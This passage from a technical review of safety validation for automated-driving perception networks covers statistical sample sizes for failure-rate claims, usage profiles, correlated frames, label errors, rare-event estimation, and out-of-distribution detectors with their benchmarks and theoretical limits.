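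Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Increasing the Confidence of Deep Neural Networks by Coverage Analysis*, show that these records can also be used to check inputs while the system is running. They store the activation patterns of images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence, and compare every new input with those patterns. They argue that the criticisms of coverage as a test measure do not apply to this use. That seems right, but the records then serve as a detector, so a team has to judge them by their misses and false alarms.

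### Redundant data, new data and safety claims

Activation traces and embeddings let a team measure how similar images are and so find redundant ones. Using one clustering method, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues found that 40 images could represent the diversity of a test set of 10,000. A team could use such clusters to decide which of 50,000 similar motorway frames to label first. It should be more cautious about deleting the rest, because two images in a cluster may differ in the one detail that causes an error. Neuron coverage is too coarse for finding redundant images, since nearly every image after the first few dozen would seem redundant.

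Latent dimensions and embeddings are also the best of these tools for guiding data collection, because people can look at the images around a gap and decide what to record. Surprise scores can pick out unusual recordings for labelling. Sign-sign coverage can direct a program that generates altered images, but a recording crew can't work out where to drive from an uncovered pair of neurons.

None of these measures is strong evidence for a safety claim, because nobody has established what a given percentage implies about errors on the road. They are more useful for checking the evidence from a written table of conditions. If all 500 images in the cell for pedestrians at night fall into one cluster, they may come from a single street, and the team should record elsewhere before relying on that cell.

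## How many test samples are enough

A filled cell shows that the team has data for it, but shows little about how often the network fails there. If a cell contains only one pedestrian, a network that misses 95% of such pedestrians still has a one-in-twenty chance of detecting that one and passing the test. To decide how many samples a cell needs, the team has to choose the failure rate it wants to rule out and how confident it wants to be.

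### Tests without a failure

Let p be the probability that the network fails a single test, such as detecting one pedestrian, and suppose that the tests are independent. The probability of passing n tests in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A team can claim with 95% confidence that p is below some limit if a network at that limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for n gives

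n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication. After 100 operations without one, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

| Tests passed without a failure | Failure rate ruled out at 95% confidence |
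|---|---|
| 1 | Above 95% |
| 50 | Above 5.8% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 5,000 | Above 0.06% |
| 29,956 | Above 0.01% |

A limit of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, is not extreme. If a car passes 200 pedestrians an hour, a network at that limit misses one every 50 hours on average.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) uses the same limit, per landing approach, for a network that detects runways. The test set had 3,488 images from nine flights. Even if those images were independent and the network handled every one correctly, they would rule out only failure rates above 0.086%, almost nine times the limit. If each flight counts as one test, they would rule out only rates above 28%. Durand et al. instead estimated the failure rate from simulated approaches, so they also call for real flights to check the simulator.

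*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that ISO 21448 applies the same rule to driving distance. If the highest acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour is one event per million kilometres, the car has to drive about 3 million kilometres without one. If an event occurs, the car fails the test. The developers cannot then extend the drive, because that would give an unsafe system a second chance to pass.

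For example, a team might plan 29,956 tests, see one failure, and extend the run to 47,400, which would have been enough if it had planned from the start to allow one failure. With this option to extend, a network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

A larger test plan that allows a few failures gives a good network a better chance of passing. A network with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 tests without a failure, but a 46% chance of completing 77,500 tests with no more than three. A network's failure rate therefore has to be well below the limit before its developers can expect to prove that the network meets it.

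Bayesian methods let an assessor continue after a failure by updating an earlier belief. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calculates how many more correct classifications would restore 95% confidence, which depends on the assessor's initial belief. Under one set of starting assumptions, confidence drops to zero after a single failure, and the paper gives no number of further tests that would restore it.

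### From one cell to 384

The earlier description of pedestrian views had 384 cells. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in every cell takes 384 × 29,956 = 11,503,104 independent labelled samples. Even then, if the network's true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 in every cell, about 19 cells would pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all the cells at once, the team needs 89,460 samples in each, or about 34 million in total.

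Pooling cells can reduce the number of samples needed. Merging the eight viewing angles leaves 48 cells, which require about 1.4 million samples. The limit then applies only to the average over all angles. Like recall for a whole class, this average can hide poor performance on a rare view. Pooling is safe only if the team has other evidence that the network performs similarly across the merged cells.

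*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) uses a subtler form of pooling for tests of driving behaviour. It treats each pass as evidence about similar test cases, within a narrower range for harder cases. This is plausible for a car's response to a slightly faster cyclist but riskier for perception, since Alcorn and colleagues found that moving an object by two pixels could make a classifier fail.

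The same paper sorts its test cases into five risk levels, and a team can also vary the limit with exposure and severity. If 24 of the 384 cells need a limit of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 is enough for the other 360, the total falls from 11.5 million samples to 1.8 million. The hazard analysis has to justify the looser limit.

Redundant sensors can reduce the number of tests needed by far more. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning et al., 2023) accepts a 4% error rate in a camera network that detects obstacles in front of a freight train, because the train combines several independent detectors. If a car's camera and lidar detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same pedestrian only 0.01% of the time. Showing that a sensor's miss rate is below 1% takes 299 tests per cell, or about 115,000 per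 sensor for all 384 cells.

This reduction in tests holds only if the cameras and lidar fail independently. Fog hampers both, and if one encounter in 1,000 happens in fog thick enough to make both miss the person, their joint failure rate is at least 0.1%, ten times the limit. A team could measure the joint rate directly by counting how often both sensors miss the same person, but showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 encounters again takes 29,956 tests.

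### How often each cell occurs on the road

A failure rate for the whole road depends on how often the car meets each condition. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, combine the cells with a weighted sum, written here with simpler symbols:

λ = Σ q_i λ_i

Here λ_i is the failure rate in cell i, and q_i is the share of inputs on the road that fall in that cell. The shares form the usage profile, which software engineers also call the operational profile. The invented figures below show what happens if the team uses the wrong profile.

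| Condition | Failure rate | Share of test data | Share on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.01% | 90% | 70% |
| Dry night | 0.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Rainy night | 2% | 1% | 5% |

The overall failure rate is 0.038% when each condition is weighted by its share of the test data, and 0.132%, about 3.5 times as high, when each is weighted by its share on the road. The network and its performance in each condition are the same in both calculations.

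A test set can also overstate the failure rate on the road. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers usually collect balanced training data so that the network performs well in every category. If each condition made up a third of the test data, the measured failure rate would be 0.70%. Tests that target weaknesses have a similar effect. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) added such tests for a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track segmenter, and both scores got worse. These tests help find faults, but their raw failure rate doesn't predict the rate on the road. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also notes that existing test cases often do not follow the ODD's probability model.

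Reweighting with the right shares corrects this if every cell has test results. An empty cell has no measured λ_i, so a cautious team would set it to 1. If that cell makes up 0.1% of driving, it adds 0.1% to the total, ten times the limit. The formula also treats all failures as equally harmful. Multiplying each term by a severity score gives expected harm instead.

The shares are also estimates, so Zhao and colleagues combine the uncertainty in q_i and λ_i into an upper limit for λ. Their cells are much smaller than "rainy night", because every input in a cell must have the same correct label. They used 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells for a toy problem with two numbers as input. Dividing an image of only 100 greyscale pixels the same way would produce 250^100 cells. In practice, a car maker has to use broad cells and sample each of them fairly.

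A profile can also go out of date. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that failure rates may not stay constant when developers update the software or the surroundings change. After an update, the team can run the new network on the old recordings, which is much cheaper than driving again. But if the developers study and correct the failures one by one, the recordings gradually become training data. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate team keep the test images and tell developers only the general characteristics of the failures.

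### Frames from the same drive

All these calculations assume independent tests. A camera recording at 30 frames per second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but if the network misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same person in the next. The number of independent tests that the frames are worth is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m is the number in each recording, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames in the same recording. For 100 recordings of 300 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, n_eff is about 199. If the network passes on all 30,000 frames, the team can therefore rule out only failure rates above 1.5%, not 0.01%. A run without failures gives no information about ρ, so the safest choice is to count each recording as one test, which raises the limit to 3%.

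Separate drives can also be dependent if they use the same streets, as the training and test recordings of nuScenes and Argoverse 2 often do. The datasets' creators split the recordings by time without separating locations. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured how many samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample.

| Data set | Validation, standard split | Test, standard split | Test, separated by location |
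|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 79.4% | 85.5% | 1.1% |
| Argoverse 2 | 45.0% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

The study trained and tested networks that draw a map of lane lines, road edges and crossings from sensor data. On nuScenes, the score of the best camera-based network, MapTRv2, dropped from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100 when the researchers separated the training and test locations. On Argoverse 2, which covers a larger area, it dropped from 65.3 to 55.2. With the standard split, another network correctly drew road edges that were completely hidden in the images, so it had probably memorised the streets.

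Adding frames made the problem harder to notice. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the standard split but by at most 0.7 points on the separated one.

The effect on pedestrian detection is probably smaller, because people, unlike road edges, move. The standard splits also keep the same vehicle from appearing in the same position in training and testing. Still, a detector could learn the background of a familiar street and do worse elsewhere, so the team should train and test on different locations if it wants to make a claim about new streets.

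Training and test sets can share locations if the claim covers only those places. Durand and colleagues deliberately train on every runway where the aircraft will land, so their test set can include the same runways. They still keep images from any one landing from appearing in both sets. A robotaxi company that operates in one district could make the same argument.

Peleska and colleagues regard independence as the crucial problem with random testing, because a network may group images differently from people. A tester who picks a cow, a car and a fallen tree may be testing the same internal feature three times. This is a good objection to hand-picked samples, but if the team draws encounters at random from the road, the 3/n limit holds regardless of how the network works internally.

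### When the labels are wrong

A test counts a failure whenever the network's answer differs from the label, even if the label is wrong. Suppose 1% of the test labels are wrong, which is lower than the rate of missing labels that Penquitt and colleagues found in KITTI and Cityscapes. About 300 of the 29,956 samples would then have a wrong label. A perfect network would disagree with all of them and appear to fail 1% of the tests, 100 times the limit. A network exactly at the limit would add about three real failures, which are impossible to tell apart from the 300 label errors using the total alone.

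People therefore have to review every disagreement between the network and the labels. Checking about 300 samples is far less work than relabelling 30,000, and it removes the false failures, but it misses every case in which the network's output matches a wrong label. If the network repeats 5% of the label errors, perhaps because the same annotators labelled its training data, 15 real failures count as passes, while a network at the limit should have only three real failures.

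To find these hidden failures, reviewers would also have to recheck a random sample of the agreements. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 hide a failure takes another 29,956 rechecks without finding one. An unlabelled pedestrian is even harder to find, since a test of recall uses only labelled ones. Test labels therefore need more care from the start than training labels, for example several annotators working separately or a second sensor. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, cite an industry white paper that similarly requires the quality of the reference data to suit the purpose of the test.

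### Estimating what nobody has recorded

Teams can estimate how much they have not seen from how often they still see something for the first time. The Good-Turing estimate does this with a simple ratio:

P(new kind) ≈ N₁ / n

The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about N₁/n, where n is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among them. Suppose a team records 10,000 encounters with objects on the road and sorts them into kinds, and 25 kinds, including a canoe and a wardrobe, appear only once. The chance that the next encounter involves a new kind is then about 25/10,000, or 0.25%. A car with 40 such encounters a day would encounter a new kind about every ten days.

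This works because 25 of the 10,000 encounters, or 0.25%, involved a kind of object that appears in none of the other 9,999. Each of those 25 would have been new if it had come last.

The estimate assumes that encounters are independent and that future ones come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, so an estimate from summer recordings does not cover snowploughs. If the team counts video frames instead of encounters, the canoe appears 50 times instead of once, and such repetition can reduce the estimate to zero. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the objects, since dividing "furniture" into wardrobes, chairs and tables creates more kinds that appear only once.

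One sample of a condition is rarely enough to train or test on. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from unseen conditions to those with too few samples. For instance, a team could use this to estimate how often its car will meet a condition for which the team has fewer than 50 samples.

Peleska and colleagues start from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a person must buy to get every coupon in a set. If 384 cells are equally common, a team needs about 2,500 random samples on average to see them all. But if one cell has a probability of one in a million, the average rises to at least a million samples, however common the others are.

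Their "coupons" are groups of images that the network processes in a similar way, calculated from its internal structure. The worked example uses invented figures:

1. There are ten types of obstacle and at most two at a time, which makes 55 combinations.
2. Each combination has three groups of missed obstacles and three of false alarms. With two further groups for correct answers, there are 332 in total.
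3. The network misses obstacles in 2% of images and raises false alarms in another 2%, spread evenly over the groups. Seeing every group then takes 52,617 random images on average.
4. Since an average batch is sometimes too small, the test uses five batches of 90,000 images each.

From these 450,000 images, Peleska and colleagues calculate with 99.9% confidence that the miss rate is below 2.09%. They also conclude that any undiscovered group has a probability of at most about 1 in 100,000, because in simulations every batch would have found a group whose probability is 1 in 10,000.

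The simple 3/n rule gives nearly the same answer, 1 in 150,000 at 95% confidence, without any analysis of the network. That analysis is meant to show that the images exercise all the relevant parts of the network, but the example contains no real network or images, so it cannot show whether this finds more errors.

### The heavy tail

Rare events are hardest for these methods to handle when there are many different kinds. Suppose 1% of encounters involve unusual objects, divided evenly among 10,000 kinds, so that each kind appears on average once in a million encounters. After 100,000 encounters, the team has seen about 950 of the kinds, but the chance that the next encounter involves an unseen kind has fallen only from 1% to 0.9%. Reducing it to 0.01% takes about 4.6 million encounters, and seeing every kind takes 9.8 million on average.

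The Good-Turing estimate still works here. About 905 kinds will have appeared exactly once in the first 100,000 encounters, which gives the correct 0.9%. But the estimate doesn't identify the unseen kinds, so the developers can't prepare for them. The coupon-collector calculation needs the probability of every kind in advance, which nobody has for objects that have never appeared. In a real heavy tail, some kinds are much rarer than one in a million, so progress slows even further.

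The 3/n limit remains valid too, because random driving includes rare objects in their true proportions. But a network that fails on these objects is hard to improve. If developers correct every failure they find in 100,000 encounters, they remove less than a tenth of the problem. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) makes this argument about ISO 21448, in which developers repeatedly find and mitigate the events that trigger hazards. If these events have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of the unknown ones may cost more than any company can afford, even if the car handles every known hazard safely.

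Sahu and Carlan also consider it infeasible to test every situation that can occur on the road. Like Salay and Czarnecki, they want the car to check for unfamiliar inputs while driving.

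## Out-of-distribution inputs and how detectors score them

To check for unfamiliar inputs while driving, a car needs an out-of-distribution detector, which scores each input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. The score may come from the perception network's outputs, the activations in one of its inner layers, or a separate network.

### Unknown objects and unfamiliar conditions

Schmidt and colleagues, who define a corner case by its near-zero probability under the collected data, distinguish semantic cases from covariate cases. Let P_X be the distribution of inputs in the data and P_Y the distribution of labels. In a semantic case, an unknown object appears in a familiar scene, such as a mattress on a sunny street. If x_part is the part of the input that shows the object, then

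P_Y(y) ≈ 0, P_X(x_part) ≈ 0 and P_X(x) > 0

In a covariate case, the objects are familiar but the whole input looks different, as when fog covers a street with ordinary cars and pedestrians:

P_X(x) ≈ 0 and P_Y(y) > 0

The semantic formula has to be read loosely, because a complete image can't be more probable than one of its parts. The condition P_X(x) > 0 means roughly that the scene as a whole still looks familiar.

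A mattress in fog is both a semantic and a covariate case. A traffic cone in the middle of a lane is harder to classify, because the object is familiar but its location is not. According to Schmidt and colleagues, the cone behaves like an unknown object if the network's output depends on location, and otherwise it is not a corner case. A child hidden behind a parked van may be neither a semantic nor a covariate case, because the image can look ordinary.

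Almost no road image will exactly match a training image, so a detector can't look up these probabilities and has to estimate how similar the image is to the training images.

### Unfamiliar, outside the ODD, or wrong

An input can be outside the training distribution, it can come from outside the ODD, and the network can process it wrongly. Each of these can happen without the other two.

| Example | Outside the training distribution | Outside the ODD | Wrong output |
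|---|---|---|---|
| The ODD includes light fog and the training data do not, but the network still finds the pedestrian | Yes | No | No |
| A driver uses a motorway function in a city, and the network, trained on city images too, finds everyone | No | Yes | No |
| The network misses a crouching pedestrian in daylight, although it trained on many similar images | No | No | Yes |

A perfect out-of-distribution detector would raise an alarm only in the foggy example, where the network's output was correct. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* that an anomaly could indicate that the vehicle has left its ODD. Anomalies can be used this way only to the extent that the training data and the ODD have the same boundaries.

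### Scores from the network's outputs

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_1, ..., z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest p_k, and a low value counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2020, uses the total instead of the shares. In its simplest form it is

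E(x) = −ln Σ e^(z_k)

A high energy (closer to zero in the example below) counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The table shows both scores for a three-class classifier with invented logits. For the pedestrian, the sum is e² + e⁹ + e⁴ ≈ 7 + 8,103 + 55 = 8,165, so the maximum softmax probability is 8,103/8,165 = 0.99 and the energy is −ln 8,165 = −9.0.

| Object | Logits (car, pedestrian, cyclist) | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
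|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 2, 9, 4 | 0.99 | −9.0 |
| Person pushing a bicycle | 1, 8, 8 | 0.50 | −8.7 |
| Mattress | −2, 5, 0 | 0.99 | −5.0 |
| Deer | 3, 10, 5 | 0.99 | −10.0 |

A detector that flags probabilities below 0.9 would flag only the person pushing a bicycle, who may be familiar from the training data but is hard to assign to one class. It misses the mattress because each of its logits is 4 lower than the pedestrian's, and subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. A detector that flags energies above −7 would catch the mattress. Both detectors miss the deer, which produces a stronger "pedestrian" response than the real pedestrian.

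*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that these mistakes also occur in practice, using classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. When the familiar images contained objects from several classes, AUROC was only around 60%. AUROC is the chance that a random familiar image is scored as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. In a comparison of 14 models, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, output-based scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Even so, Li and colleagues consider the maximum softmax probability highly competitive with newer scores.

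### Distances in feature space

Just before the last layer, a classifier represents the input as a list of numbers h, its features. To calculate a Mahalanobis distance, developers work out the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, together with a matrix Σ that records how the features vary. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

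Multiplying by the inverse of Σ makes a deviation count for less in a direction where the training data vary a lot. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 4 and 1, an input 4 units from the average along the first scores (4/4)² = 1, while one 4 units away along the second scores (4/1)² = 16.

Any such distance depends on which features the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Because the network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, their features overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54%.

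The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that each class forms a single cloud of points. A nearest-neighbour score drops this assumption and compares the input with stored training examples. Schmidt and colleagues use the squared distance to the 50th nearest training image:

d(x) = ‖h − h₍₅₀₎‖²

Using the distance to the 50th nearest neighbour instead of the first prevents one odd training image from making everything near it look familiar. But the car has to store and search the training features. PixOOD, a detector for road scenes, reduces these features to 1,000 typical examples per class (de Martino, Aromolo et al., 2026, *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*). For each small image patch, it combines the distance to the nearest of these examples with the class's logit, and flags the patch if no class fits it well.

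### Reconstruction and evidence

An autoencoder learns to rebuild familiar images accurately, so a large difference between an image x and its reconstruction x̂ may indicate an unfamiliar one:

r(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

Some detectors for road scenes rebuild the image from the segmentation and compare it with the original. If the network has labelled a mattress as road, the rebuilt image shows road there, so the two images differ where the mattress is. De Martino and colleagues report that such methods tend to raise false alarms on complex or repetitive textures, which are hard to rebuild accurately. These methods can also miss objects that look like the road, such as a grey box on grey asphalt.

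Evidential networks try to separate conflicting evidence from missing evidence. Instead of one probability per class, the network outputs a positive number κ_k for each, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The expected probability of class k is κ_k / Σκ_j, and the uncertainty is

u = K / Σ κ_k

With three classes, the values (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give each class a probability of one third. The uncertainty is 3/3 = 1 in the first case and 3/300 = 0.01 in the second, so an ambiguous but familiar object need not be scored as unknown. However, κ is an output of the network, and training on familiar images alone does not ensure that it will be small for unfamiliar ones.

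### Images, pixels and objects

An unknown object usually affects a small part of the image, while fog affects nearly all of it. Suppose a mattress covers 800 pixels of an image measuring 2,048 by 1,024, and raises the uncertainty there from 0.1 to 0.9. The average over the whole image rises only from 0.1000 to 0.1003. Per-pixel scores show the mattress clearly, but they can produce scattered false alarms and don't by themselves establish that the whole scene is unusual.

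Scoring whole objects reduces the scatter, but if the scores are attached to an object detector's boxes, an object without a box gets no score. Mask-based segmentation avoids this problem because the network predicts a region for each known class, and the out-of-distribution detector flags any pixels outside all of those regions.

Schmidt and colleagues use two detectors. One scores pixels to find unknown objects, and the other scores the whole image to detect unfamiliar conditions. To score the image, they average the features over all positions and either find the nearest neighbours or fit a Gaussian mixture, which models the training features as a set of bell-shaped clusters.

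The image scores were tested on networks trained on Cityscapes. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of the Gaussian mixture and of averaging the pixel uncertainties from two evidential networks, U3HS and Prior2Former. Nearest neighbours scored within one point of the Gaussian mixture on every data set.

| Unfamiliar images | Gaussian mixture | Average uncertainty, U3HS | Average uncertainty, Prior2Former |
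|---|---|---|---|
| Indian streets (IDD) | 99.8 | 9.5 | 70.2 |
| German streets, different cameras (A2D2) | 99.9 | 37.0 | 18.5 |
| Real fog, rain, snow and night (ACDC) | 99.9 | 29.5 | 44.9 |
| Cityscapes with artificial rain | 99.1 | 44.6 | 49.7 |
| Cityscapes with artificial fog | 84.5 | 50.2 | 66.0 |

Average uncertainty was often worse than random guessing at detecting out-of-distribution images. U3HS usually assigned lower uncertainty to images of Indian streets than to images of the German streets it was trained on. Reversing that score would give an AUROC of 90.5%, but a team would need out-of-distribution images to find out that it should be reversed.

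The Gaussian mixture's near-perfect results are partly due to differences between cameras. IDD, A2D2 and ACDC differ from Cityscapes in camera and location, so the detector could have separated the images without using the weather. The artificial rain and fog test weather detection more fairly because they were added to Cityscapes photographs.

The detector also became more sensitive as simulated sensor faults got worse. It reliably detected white boxes only if they covered at least about 0.7% of the image, the area of a square 121 pixels wide at Cityscapes' resolution. It could therefore miss a smaller box that hides a distant pedestrian.

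### Lost cargo in fog

Light fog was the hardest to detect. On Cityscapes, the Gaussian mixture's AUROC was 67.8% in light fog, 87.2% in medium fog and 98.5% in dense fog. Across the same three levels, Prior2Former's segmentation score, which measures the overlap between predicted and labelled regions, fell from 75.8 to 73.6 to 68.5. Schmidt and colleagues argue that missing light fog matters less because light fog does little harm to the network's output.

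Their second fog experiment makes this less reassuring. They added artificial fog to Lost and Found, a data set of small obstacles on roads, and measured how well the two networks found the obstacles. They calculated average precision over pixels instead of boxes. The false alarm rate is the percentage of ordinary pixels flagged when the threshold is low enough to find 95% of the obstacle pixels.

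| Fog | AUROC for detecting the fog | U3HS: average precision | U3HS: false alarm rate | Prior2Former: average precision | Prior2Former: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.8 | 26.1 | 66.6 | 16.8 |
| Light | 60.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 67.6 | 16.0 |
| Medium | 70.3 | 49.6 | 43.8 | 68.2 | 15.3 |
| Dense | 88.2 | 50.1 | 40.8 | 69.6 | 17.6 |

Prior2Former did about equally well in all conditions. But U3HS's false alarm rate rose from 26.1% to 45.4% in light fog, where the image score was little better than guessing. Fog that barely affects the segmentation of common objects can therefore disrupt the detection of unknown ones. The fog was artificial, so the effects may differ in size in real fog.

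### Road-anomaly benchmarks

Simple out-of-distribution scores do poorly on unknown objects in road scenes. *OoDDINO* (2025) compares several methods on the Lost and Found images in the Fishyscapes benchmark. Maximum softmax probability had an average precision of 40.3 and Mahalanobis distance had 56.6, while the paper's own method, which combines pixel scores with a large object detector, reached 93.1.

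No detector leads everywhere. The table shows average precision for three recent detectors, as compiled by Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) in *LARAD*.

| Benchmark | LARAD | UNO | PixOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, general anomalies | 96.6 | 96.3 | 68.9 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, road obstacles | 90.6 | 93.2 | 88.9 |
| RoadAnomaly | 94.1 | 88.5 | 96.4 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 77.8 | 74.8 | 93.6 |

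PixOOD is the best of the three on two benchmarks and by far the worst on another, so a team that relies on a single benchmark could easily pick a poor detector.

Mu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how detectors are trained. Developers often train a detector to spot unknown objects by pasting objects from other photo collections into street scenes, and the detector may learn to recognise foreign textures instead. It can then miss a traffic cone in the lane because cones look familiar. To train their detector, LARAD, they moved objects already in Cityscapes onto the road and added more than 6,000 such images to the training data. This raised average precision on RoadAnomaly from 92.1 to 94.1, but LARAD still falsely flagged a carriage and some distant mountains.

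Language models can also provide information about objects missing from the driving data. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) aligned image features with text, which raised an existing detector's average precision on Fishyscapes Lost and Found from 46.0 to 69.5. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used text prompts for out-of-distribution objects and reports 75.0 without retraining the network.

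The benchmarks also leave out most of the image. De Martino and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually score only the road and pavement and ignore buildings, vegetation and sky. On Lost and Found, a small version of PixOOD had an average precision of 87.5 when scored this way. When they scored the full frame, average precision fell to 0.2 because the detector raised so many false alarms away from the road.

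A car could ignore alarms away from the road, but it would have to find the road by itself, whereas the benchmark takes the road's outline from human labels. If the network misclassifies the road around an obstacle as pavement or vegetation, the car could ignore the alarm for that obstacle.

Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. De Martino and colleagues sped up the small version of PixOOD from about four images per second to 75 on a computer designed for vehicles. However, it reached that speed on images 640 pixels wide, while the average precision of 87.5 came from images 2,048 pixels wide. In their railway tests, the same design was less accurate at 640 pixels than at higher resolutions.

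### Naming the operating conditions

None of these scores identifies what is unusual about an input, so they can't establish whether the car is still inside its ODD. A vision-language model can name the conditions in an image without being trained for that task, and software can check those conditions against the ODD. This could detect when the motorway function is running in a city, which is outside its ODD even though the images are familiar.

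*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* tested 232 conditions with ten images each and found such models too unreliable to be the car's only check. The conditions covered road markings, weather and signs, including signs that were hard to read. GPT-4o's recall depended heavily on the prompt. It was 0.40 with one long list of conditions, 0.59 with the list split among five specialised prompts, and 0.73 with step-by-step instructions added as well.

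Asking for the type of street first and then for conditions that fit it reduced recall to 0.22, since a mistake in the first step affected everything after it. The best prompt used more than 24,000 text tokens (word fragments) per image and submitted the image five times, which would take a lot of computation to repeat continuously in a car.

The prompt was chosen using the same images that were used to compare the models, so 0.73 may be slightly optimistic. Most of the images show daytime scenes. Because each image has only one label, the test could not measure false alarms.

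A second test, on street scenes from Mapillary Vistas, did measure false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 98% of the labelled items, but 29% of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92%, with 18% of its detections wrong. The categories were broader and more common than in the first test, which probably explains the higher recall. In a car, each false alarm could trigger an unnecessary stop. The prompts also use a fixed list of conditions, so the method can miss any condition not on the list.

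### What no detector can guarantee

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, investigated when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. Let R_in be the error rate on familiar inputs, R_out the error rate on unfamiliar ones, and α the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. The overall error rate is

R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out

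They call detection learnable if one algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable R in every situation under consideration. They prove that no algorithm can do this if every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is possible.

One reason is that in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs can overlap. At a distance, a mannequin and a pedestrian may produce the same pixels. Whether flagging those pixels reduces the overall error depends on how often the car passes mannequins, and training data without mannequins contain no information about that frequency.

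Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Suppose familiar inputs come in so many rare kinds that any training set misses most of them. A missing kind may be familiar but not yet recorded, or it may be unfamiliar. The training data can be the same in both cases, so the algorithm produces the same detector, which makes many mistakes in one of them.

Fang and colleagues proved this second result for detectors of limited complexity. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) extended it to all detectors, disproving one of the earlier paper's conjectures. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that the problem remains when success is measured by AUROC instead of the error rate.

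Garov and Chaudhuri show that out-of-distribution detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest, which is a nearest-neighbour score with τ as its threshold. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, a fixed number of training examples is always enough.

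Garov and Chaudhuri assume a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This is reasonable for a camera that suddenly produces static, but not for weather, because fog thickens gradually. They also assume smooth probability densities and convexity. Convexity would mean that a blend of any two familiar inputs is also familiar, but blending two street photographs produces a double exposure, which is not a familiar input.

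Fang and colleagues also proved that, when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap, a standard type of network can learn to tell them apart if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but the number is so large that the theorem offers no practical guarantee. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers need different algorithms for different settings and shouldn't expect one that always works.

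### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues make a more practical criticism. A classifier's uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose among the known labels, and a feature distance measures how unusual the input is in the respects that help to separate those labels. Neither is the probability that the input comes from a different distribution. They argue that the usual remedies don't close this gap:

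- **Larger networks.** They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with features from a very large network, its AUROC fell more than five points short of perfect. A more complex classifier might have done better, so this is not a strict limit.
- **Ensembles and similar methods.** These measure disagreement among plausible versions of a network. More training data reduce the disagreement, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.
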